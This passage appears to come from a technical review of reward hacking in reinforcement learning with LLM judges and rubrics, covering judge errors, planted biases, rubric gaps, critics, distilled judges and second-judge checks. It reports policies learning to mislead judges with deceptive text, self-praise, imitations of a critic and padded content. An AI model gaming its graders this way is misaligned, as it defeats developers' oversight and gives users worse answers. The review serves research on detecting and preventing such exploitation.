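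A pattern that works half the time has an expected advantage of +0.75 when $q_0$ is 0.20 and −0.29 when $q_0$ is 0.64, so training would reinforce it on hard problems and suppress it on easy ones. The one wrong prediction fits this explanation. It named a pattern that never spread, and the judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% average. Propensity multiplied by expected advantage was also a better predictor than exposure of which patterns the policy would exploit at all. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

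The same formula explains why the first pattern doesn't always last. Once it makes up most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches the pattern's own, so the pattern gains no further advantage. A pattern that the judge accepts even more often can then take over, if the policy still produces it occasionally. In three of the six runs in which Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, the second had replaced the first by the end. A developer who measures exposure only once, before training, will miss these changes.

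Estimating propensity took only 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of what one training run produces. But a developer can only measure patterns that someone has already thought of, and these experiments used one small policy and problems with whole-number answers. Judges that apply rubrics probably make a more common kind of error. Fan and Yoon's judges, for example, usually gave credit for generic statements, which language models often produce. Such a pattern could have high exposure from the first training step without anyone adding it by fine-tuning.

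## How much inflation rubric-based training produces

Rubric-based training can inflate a score in two ways. In a *judge error*, the judge gives credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In a *rubric gap*, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters, such as a penalty for false statements. Using a better judge reduces judge errors but doesn't fix rubric gaps.

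Mahmoud and colleagues measured both effects. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with model-written rubrics, two on about 12,500 medical prompts and two on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one copy had a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other had a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses to new prompts but supplied no reward. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, so any difference between their scores comes from the judges.

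On the untrained model's responses, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of verdicts in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why weak ones remain common.

### New credit that the panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited, because these show what the policy is currently learning. For each criterion of each prompt, let $N = 1$ if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise $N$ and $J$ are 0. With $w$ for the criterion's points, and sums over all criteria of all prompts, the *exploitation rate* is

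$$\frac{\sum wNJ}{\sum wN}$$

If the judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 5, the rate is 50%.

| Field | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The training score kept rising under the weak judge while the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern in medicine. The panel gave them higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

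A rate could rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more. The policy writes new responses at each checkpoint, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and these make up a larger share of new credit as real learning slows. This is probably not the main explanation, because the strong judge's rate stayed flat even after its medical policy had stopped improving on HealthBench.

The 15–21% rate under the strong judge is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, because a credit is cleared if even one panel member approves it. However, they also compared the graders with about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, the strong judge scored 80.2, the unanimous panel 80.5 and the weak judge 76.3. The panel is hardly closer to the experts than the strong judge is, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's own mistakes.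 Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes because their errors overlap, so the panel's three judges may also provide fewer than three independent opinions.

Here too, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how it would perform in training. The weak judge agreed with the experts' verdicts only about four points less often than the strong one, but it gave roughly seven times as much credit that the panel rejected.

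GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation for each of the 53,447 rejected credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into groups. In 36% of cases, the judge had given credit when the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it had counted something as stated when the response had not stated it, and in 29% it had accepted content that was only related to what the criterion required. These proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training, so a different judge may make the same kinds of mistakes, even if it makes fewer.

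### The effect on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Training had used neither GPT-4.1 nor HealthBench's rubrics.

| Training step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
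| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives the loss as 25%, but its scores work out to 19%.) It still finished 6.3 points above the untrained model, so much of what it learned was useful, at least by HealthBench's rubrics. Training with the strong judge produced a gain about 4 points larger.

A developer with only the weak judge would not have known when to stop, because its score was still rising at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write ten responses to each of 300 questions, and calculate how probable those responses are with and without the rubric in the prompt:

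$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big(\ell^{\text{without rubric}} - \ell^{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric much as it would with it. In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of when the score did.

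The method works because the policy can already do much of what the rubric requires when it sees the criteria. The panel gave the untrained model 75% of the medical points with the rubric in its prompt and 25% without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric in the prompt above 38%. But the gap is measured against responses written to the rubric, so it can't be used to detect anything the rubric omits.

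### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of their own. Their reward was

$$r = s + 0.5\,b$$

where $s$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if the response shows a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was a particular vocabulary, tone or format, or praise for the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench or on VerInstruct, a dataset for following instructions, with one planted bias in each run.

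They defined exploitation as starting when the full reward had pulled away from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

| Training data | Planted bias | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Final test score |
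|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Vocabulary | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Vocabulary | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

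Policies trained on HealthBench were also tested on it, and the others were tested on IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. In two further runs, one with the tone bias on VerInstruct and one with the format bias on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bias.

The policy was quicker to exploit features that good responses already tended to have, perhaps because training reinforced those features along with the good work. It took longest to find the bias towards self-praise, but that bias did the most damage. On HealthBench, it left the policy 11.3 points below the run with no planted bias and 6.7 points below the untrained model.

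Each biased run differed from its clean counterpart only in the planted bonus, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence that a judge's bias can make a policy worse. The size of the harm is less informative because the half-point bonus was large and the experiments used one small policy. The ordinary judge also had unknown biases, which affected every run.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent to look for exploitation in training logs. They gave it the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the planted bonus. Its best version dated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined each training step on its own, missed three of the six cases. A developer may therefore be able to spot some exploitation by comparing early responses with late ones, without paying for a second judge.

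### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tracked a judge's natural errors using a second judge. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the same responses to benchmark questions. The medical policies answered HealthBench Hard, and the science policies answered 368 of ResearchQA's 703 validation questions. The results exclude the other 335 because they also occurred in the training data.

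For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, scores from both Claude and GPT-4o-mini rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 points to as much as 44, so training added about 15 points to a gap that mostly existed from the start. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with reward models.

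The scores Claude gave fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, which is better evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap between them, because Claude being stricter by a fixed amount would explain the gap but not the fall. The fall could also occur if Claude became stricter as the policy's style changed, but late responses contained many repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that quality really declined.

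These results suggest that new prompts are not enough to make open training safe. The benchmark questions and their rubrics were new to the policy, yet a developer who reported GPT-4o-mini's score would have shown steady improvement on HealthBench Hard.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria, typically 30% or 50%, at each training step. All responses to the same prompt face the same reduced rubric, so the comparison within each group stays fair. On average, this only rescales a response's lead over its group, and GRPO's standardisation cancels the change. What matters is the added noise. If $f$ is the share of criteria dropped and $a_k$ is the number of points by which a response leads its group on criterion $k$, the variance of the lead is

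$$f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

Suppose one response leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 5 points for the first response and only 1.6 for the second. A response that uses a trick to satisfy one valuable criterion therefore gets a much less reliable reward than one that does slightly better on many. Yang and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind their method and don't claim to have proved that it explains the results.

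The following table shows Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

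Nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% of the rubric dropped, and it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2. That is no better than training on the full rubric, so the medical gains could be due to chance. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest policy are more convincing.

Dropout also left most of the gap between the judges. With half the criteria dropped, the average gap for the largest policy fell from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science. The best score during training hardly changed in medicine and rose by about 2 points in science. Dropout mainly slows the decline after that peak, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from it.

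### Adding a critic

Another way to reduce judge errors is to help the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the training judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept fixed throughout.

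In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was $1-r$. The critic is only for training, so users of the finished model would see only the solver's first answer.

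| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The absolute gain was only 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues consider stability more important. Accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas with the judge alone it soon fell while the reward kept rising. This stability is valuable on tasks without known answers, because a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't tell exactly when to stop training.

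The baseline policy learned to influence the judge instead of solving the problem. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Critics can exploit a judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50–150 words. With a weakened judge, the critic still invented errors and misquoted the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a defence attorney and mostly don't mind if it argues unfairly, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. But they worry that the word limit could prevent the critic from explaining subtle mistakes.

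The experiment tested only judge errors, because a mathematics problem has one correct answer and the instruction to the judge left out nothing important. Kenton and colleagues have yet to test debate on open-ended tasks. With medical rubrics, a critic could point out that the judge had given credit for content that the answer lacked. But if the judge may count only the listed criteria, pointing out a false statement that no criterion covers would not change the score.

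### When the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues' other main result concerns rubric gaps. They had the panel compare final responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model's responses on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

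The panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. The table shows how the average rating changed with training, both on these prompts and on HealthBench conversations.

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
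| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the points were for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and 8.6% were for avoiding mistakes or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with a bad one. During training, the share of inclusion points that the policy earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of points it earned for avoiding problems fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

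Responses nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Responses that earned more inclusion points also tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect did not rise. The trained policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

The instructions to the panel may have exaggerated the decline. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so a long answer would score lower than a short one with the same error rate. Under the instructions, a short, accurate answer should also beat a longer one with several errors. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is not neutral. No human raters compared the two models. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and each setting had only one training run. They suggest changing the balance of the rubric as a direct test.

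*Eat Your Precision* (2026) comes close to that test by training with a reward for precision instead of the usual reward for covering criteria. On the same 1–7 scales, its policy scored higher than one trained for coverage by 2.64 points for conciseness, 1.67 for safety, 1.30 for relevance and 0.76 for factual correctness. Completeness was nearly the same, only 0.05 points higher. Changing what the reward measures improved the qualities that had suffered most in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, with no apparent loss of content.

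Judge errors and rubric gaps can also affect the same policy. In a medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training raised a policy's coverage score by 5.5 points but lowered its score on physicians' criteria by 28.1 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is unrelated to the training judge. When graded by a judge from the training judge's family, the policy gained 17.7 points and lost only 8.2. The share of physicians' criteria that the related judge credited and DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% before training to between 44.1% and 46.2% in three separate runs, so, unlike most results of this kind, the increase can't be explained by one unusual run.

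### Hidden and independent graders with the same gaps

Keeping the judge out of training does not fix a rubric that omits what matters. When GPT-4.1 graded Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge policy with HealthBench's official rubrics, its score rose from 21.4% to 31.6%. Training had used neither that grader nor those rubrics, so this result meets even a strict standard of separation. Yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model in 407 (57%) of the 718 HealthBench conversations where it had a clear majority both with and without the rubric. Criteria that reward inclusion carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench too, so a policy that learns to include more from training on one set of rubrics will also do well on the other.

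Independent graders have the same limitation if they all follow one rubric. The panel's judges came from three companies, and all three rated the original model higher overall when they graded without the rubric. Removing the rubric therefore revealed a problem that a more varied panel would have missed if it had kept using it. To catch this problem, the grading criteria also need to be independent, and at least one grader should judge the whole response without the rubric.

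An advantage of open training is that the developer can see the rubric and try to fix it. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this before training starts, on the grounds that existing remedies act during training and leave the rubric's defects in place. But a developer who trains on an official rubric without fixing it rewards the policy for exploiting every gap, and those exploits will look like progress on the benchmark that uses the same rubric.

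Hiding the official rubric can also mean relying on one written by a model, which has its own defects. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written rubrics on questions that couldn't be answered from the supplied documents, so an honest response had to say so. One question asked for the exact probability that a drug prevents COVID-19, though the documents reported no prevention trials. The model-written rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%. The judge followed the rubric correctly, so a response that gave this unsupported figure scored 100, while an honest one scored 36.

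Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5 then attacked the rubrics by trying to write a high-scoring answer to each question, and a separate check compared each answer with a list of claims the evidence allowed. The attack succeeded on 8% of questions for the best rubric writer and 26% for the worst. On 45 of the hardest questions, it never succeeded against rubrics built from the lists of allowed claims. That comparison is partly circular, because the check used the same lists.

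The rates also depend heavily on which model does the checking. Qin and colleagues ran different checkers on the same rubrics, answers and scores for one set of 45 hard questions. The success rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The experiment shows that capable models write exploitable rubrics, but not how often.

Qin and colleagues also tested 18 of the hard questions without an attacker. An ordinary model wrote five answers to each without seeing the rubric, and the judge used a model-written rubric to choose the best. The judge chose an honest answer for all 13 questions that had one, while the other five had no honest answers to choose from. Choosing among a few ordinary answers didn't expose the flaws that a deliberate attack could find, but a policy in training produces far more answers and learns from every score. Qin and colleagues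 have not tested the effect of training on these rubrics.

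## Whether a second judge reveals the inflation

In several of these experiments, a second judge's scores revealed the inflation by levelling off or falling while the training judge's kept rising. But a second judge's approval doesn't prove that a policy has improved, because outputs that fool one judge can also fool another. In 2026, researchers trained a policy that fooled its training judge, a much larger judge and the judge used in a popular benchmark. Agreement can also be justified, as in other work where different graders agreed almost perfectly because they all had access to the right answer.

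### Small judges that imitate a gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a strong "gold" judge stands in for true quality. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It scored responses from many models on a whole-number scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then used about 164,000 scored responses to train smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate the gold judge.

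Some of the small judges learned to output a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scoring close to the gold judge, though it mainly reduced badly formatted output.

Each small judge supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps, on prompts the judges had not trained on. Both the small judge and the gold judge then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 further prompts.

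The gold score eventually fell with every non-reasoning judge, while most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but they did not prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths that Liu and colleagues tried. The second judge worked as intended here, because a developer watching the gold score would have known to stop.

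With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This is stronger evidence than many published results have, because the prompts were new and the second judge was far larger than the training judge and came from another company.

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs from one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The policy had stopped doing what users asked. Its outputs consistently contained text that misled the judge about their quality, and the late jump in the gold score probably came when the policy learned to write such text. The gold judge's instructions already told it to look for responses crafted to win a high score and rate them very poorly. Rewriting those instructions to target the pattern did not help.

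### A judge that took no part in training

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses different prompts and asks the judge to compare each answer with a baseline model's instead of scoring it alone. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training the policy or the small judges.

Liu and colleagues trained a second Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses. The table shows both policies' style-adjusted results, where 50% means a tie with the baseline.

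| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, judge compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, judge scores single responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.5% | 9.2% |

On this benchmark, a small model that had learned to mislead judges scored higher for writing than Gemini 2.5. Without the style adjustment, the policy trained on pairs scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

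This is a serious problem for the view that hiding the reporting grader is enough, since GPT-4.1 was as hidden as a grader can be. But the deception did not transfer equally well in every case. The policy trained on single scores lost to the baseline on hard prompts, and policies that started from two Qwen models did not match the Llama policy's results. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 are also both from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than judges from two companies would. Liu and colleagues did not report scores from Gemini 2.5, Arena-Hard's other default judge. Their result shows that an excluded judge can be fooled, but not that every excluded judge would be.

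### Why distilling a judge is a form of leakage

Information from the gold judge, the grader used for reporting, reached the policies indirectly, because the small judges had learned from it and the policies learned from the small judges. A developer might still describe the gold judge as held out, since it never scored a response during policy training.

In a control experiment to test which information mattered, Liu and colleagues trained two more reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, using the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning. In a separate experiment, they gave a non-reasoning judge rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement.

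| Training judge | What it received from the gold judge | Agreement | Policies' gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, non-reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14 billion, non-reasoning | Scores and rubrics | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Eventually fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
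| 8 billion, reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement with the gold judge doesn't explain the pattern. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than one point, yet the gold score fell with one and rose with the other. The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than any other in the table, but the gold score still fell.

A plausible explanation is that a small judge learns from scores how the gold judge rates ordinary responses, and also learns from the reasoning how it arrives at those ratings. A small judge trained on the reasoning would then score strange text as the gold judge would, even if neither saw such text in training. A policy that misleads this small judge would therefore probably mislead the gold judge too.

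Results from judges that learned shorter reasoning fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues also had the gold judge reason at lower effort, so that an 8-billion-parameter judge learned to write 200 or 43 tokens of reasoning instead of about 980. The gold score was lowest with the shortest reasoning, and neither version matched the original. These judges were also less accurate, so the amount of reasoning was not the only difference. Reasoning alone was not enough, since an untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned in its own way produced little improvement in the gold score. Distillation was not always enough either, since the gold score still declined with a 1.7-billion-parameter distilled judge, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of that size.

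Liu and colleagues wanted a high gold score, so they describe the distilled judges as more effective. If the gold judge is meant to serve as a check, the same result means the check failed. A developer who distils a cheap training judge from GPT-4.1's reasoning and then publishes GPT-4.1's scores would have the same problem. To tell whether two judges are separate, we therefore need to know what each was trained on, as well as which one supplied the reward.

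### Graders that can see the answer

*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) found much more reassuring results on mathematics. Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five different rewards and had five scorers grade the same saved answers to 1,819 test questions. Three scorers were programs that compared the final answer with the stored one in different ways. The other two were Qwen2.5 language models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters. A question counted as solved if the scorer accepted at least one of 32 attempts.

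The untrained model solved 61% to 65% of the questions, depending on the scorer. Every trained policy gained 28 to 33 points under all five scorers, and the scorers differed by at most 1.1 points on any one policy's gain. The table shows some of these gains.

| Reward used in training | Gain by exact match | Gain by 72B judge | Gain by 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, first run | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.2 |
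| Exact match, second run | 29.3 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Exact match, third run | 29.0 | 29.3 | 29.4 |
| 72B judge | 32.9 | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| 7B judge | 32.9 | 33.2 | 33.0 |

Policies trained on a model judge did not score noticeably higher under that judge than under exact match, so using the same judge for training and evaluation caused almost no inflation. Repeating the training with a different random seed changed the gain by up to 4 points, far more than changing the scorer did. A developer with a limited budget would have learned more here from a second training run than from a second judge.

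The five scorers probably agreed because they all received the reference answer. Even the model judges mostly had to check whether two answers matched, so a persuasive but wrong solution had little chance of scoring well. The result therefore supports sharing a judge when that judge can see the answer, but it provides little evidence about judges of open-ended advice.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on similar school-level mathematics problems, using judges that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points, but the judges' acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it.

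With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judges caused that policy's lack of improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with correct answers.

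Some solutions that fooled these judges looked ordinary. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A second judge may overlook such a slip for the same reason as the first. Wang found that larger judges within a family were harder to fool. But late in training, even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers from the policies it was training, and every other judge accepted at least three quarters.

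### Judges that start near the maximum

Fetanat used only the two Qwen judges for code, and they graded the programs without running them. Even before training, the model scored 96.0% and 95.5% with these judges on 421 programming problems, so neither score could rise by more than about 4.5 points. The table converts the score gains into numbers of problems.

| Training judge | Gain by 72B judge | Gain by 7B judge |
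|---|---|---|
| 72B, first run | 0.71 points (3 problems) | 0.48 points (2 problems) |
| 72B, second run | 0.71 points (3 problems) | 1.43 points (6 problems) |
| 7B | 0.24 points (1 problem) | 0.71 points (3 problems) |

All six gains are positive, so a developer who tested one policy with either judge could have reported an improvement. But the judges ranked the policies differently, and the gains are small enough to be due to chance. Fetanat had not saved the verdicts on individual problems and so could not calculate the uncertainty. The positive gains from both judges are almost no evidence that the policies improved.

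Running the programs against tests would have been a better check, but Fetanat found four faults in the software that ran them. For example, one set of tests never ran. Each fault could only make wrong programs pass, so Fetanat withheld the results and dropped the policies that had trained on the faulty tests.

Tests can also be too strict. On MBPP, one of the two benchmarks, the tests called a function by a name that the prompt never gave the model. The 72B judge scored untrained models more than 80 points higher than these tests did, but most of that gap came from the tests rather than from leniency in the judge. When Fetanat added the names to the prompts, the share of problems that Qwen solved within 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. On the other benchmark, HumanEval, which supplies the names, the judge scored models only 5 to 9 points above the tests.

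In a companion study, the judge was clearly at fault. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, generated new answers from two of the trained models and found that 63% and 67% of them were not valid Python, compared with under 1% originally. Nearly all the errors in the second model's code were mismatched closing brackets. The 72B judge's score for that model fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%, and the judge accepted 61% of the invalid programs, all of which Python's own syntax check rejects using almost no compute.

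Nobody knows what damaged the answers. The saved models may have loaded incorrectly, and there is no evidence that the policies had learned to exploit the judge. Still, the case shows how much damage a judge's score can hide. The scoring rule was partly responsible because it required only one accepted answer per problem. With a single attempt, the judge rated the damaged model 16 points below the untrained one. With 128 attempts, that gap shrank to 0.7 points, but running the programs still showed a gap of about 16.

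### Second judges in current practice

A common precaution is to report results with a larger judge from the same model family as the training judge. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* does this to test a reward formula for rubrics whose criteria depend on one another. For example, the formula gives less credit for using evidence if the response got the facts wrong. Qwen3-8B supplied the training reward, and Qwen3-32B graded the published results with the same official rubrics. The stated purpose was to avoid grading a policy with the model that had trained it.

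This check is weak on its own because models from one family tend to share mistakes, so the paper adds graders from outside that family. The table compares the new formula's average lead, in points, over a plain weighted sum under both kinds of grader.

| Benchmark | Lead by Qwen3-32B | Lead by outside grader |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 7.3 | 6.3 (GPT-4.1) |
| WritingBench | 5.9 | 5.4 (the benchmark's own grading model) |
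| PLawBench, on legal cases | 7.1 | 6.3 (Gemini) |

Between 86% and 92% of the lead remained. The new formula also won 72.9% of blind human comparisons, not counting ties. These results are good evidence that the formula beats a plain sum, but weaker evidence of how much either policy improved, because both trained with the same judge and any inflation they share cancels in the comparison. The outside graders and the human raters also judged responses by the rubrics, so they could not reveal a flaw in the rubrics.

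Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small Qwen3 model to rewrite search queries. Part of the reward depended on whether the search found passages containing the answer, and part came from a judge with a rubric based on experts' assessments. To check the result, they had a frozen model answer each question from the passages found, and two other judges, OpenCompass and Mistral-7B, rated the answers without a rubric. Mistral-7B comes from a different model family than the training judge.

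Adding the rubric to the reward raised the average rating by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is tiny, but it appeared with both judges, at all three weights given to the rubric, and whether the search returned three passages or ten. The share of questions whose answer appeared in the top three passages, which doesn't depend on a judge, also rose from 71.9% to as much as 74.0%.

The judges could see the reference answer, and the policy didn't write the text they rated. These two features of the design probably matter more than the choice of model families. The Llama policy put misleading text in front of a judge, but a policy that controls only a search query has no direct way to do that.

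Bansal and colleagues give two other reasons for confidence, and neither is convincing. They take the steady disagreement between their judges, about 0.12, as a sign that the judges score independently. For two judges, this measure is half the difference between their scores. Mistral-7B's ratings were about 0.21 higher on average, so a constant difference in leniency would alone produce about 0.11.

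They also argue that a rubric that rewarded superficial features would raise the training score but not the outside judges' scores, so a rise in both is a sign of genuine quality. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is a counterexample, because the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all gave high scores to a policy that had stopped answering its users.

### What agreement and disagreement justify

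If the training judge's score rises while a second judge's falls, the developer should distrust the training score and consider stopping. The scores don't show which judge is wrong, as the missing function names in MBPP demonstrate, so someone has to read the responses where the judges disagree.

More often both judges' scores rise, but the second judge's rises less. The smaller gain is then the better one to publish, but it is not a corrected estimate of the true gain. It is still too high on average if the two judges' errors are positively correlated, by the earlier formula for correlated errors. It can be too low if the second judge penalizes something harmless that the training judge rewards, such as a particular format.

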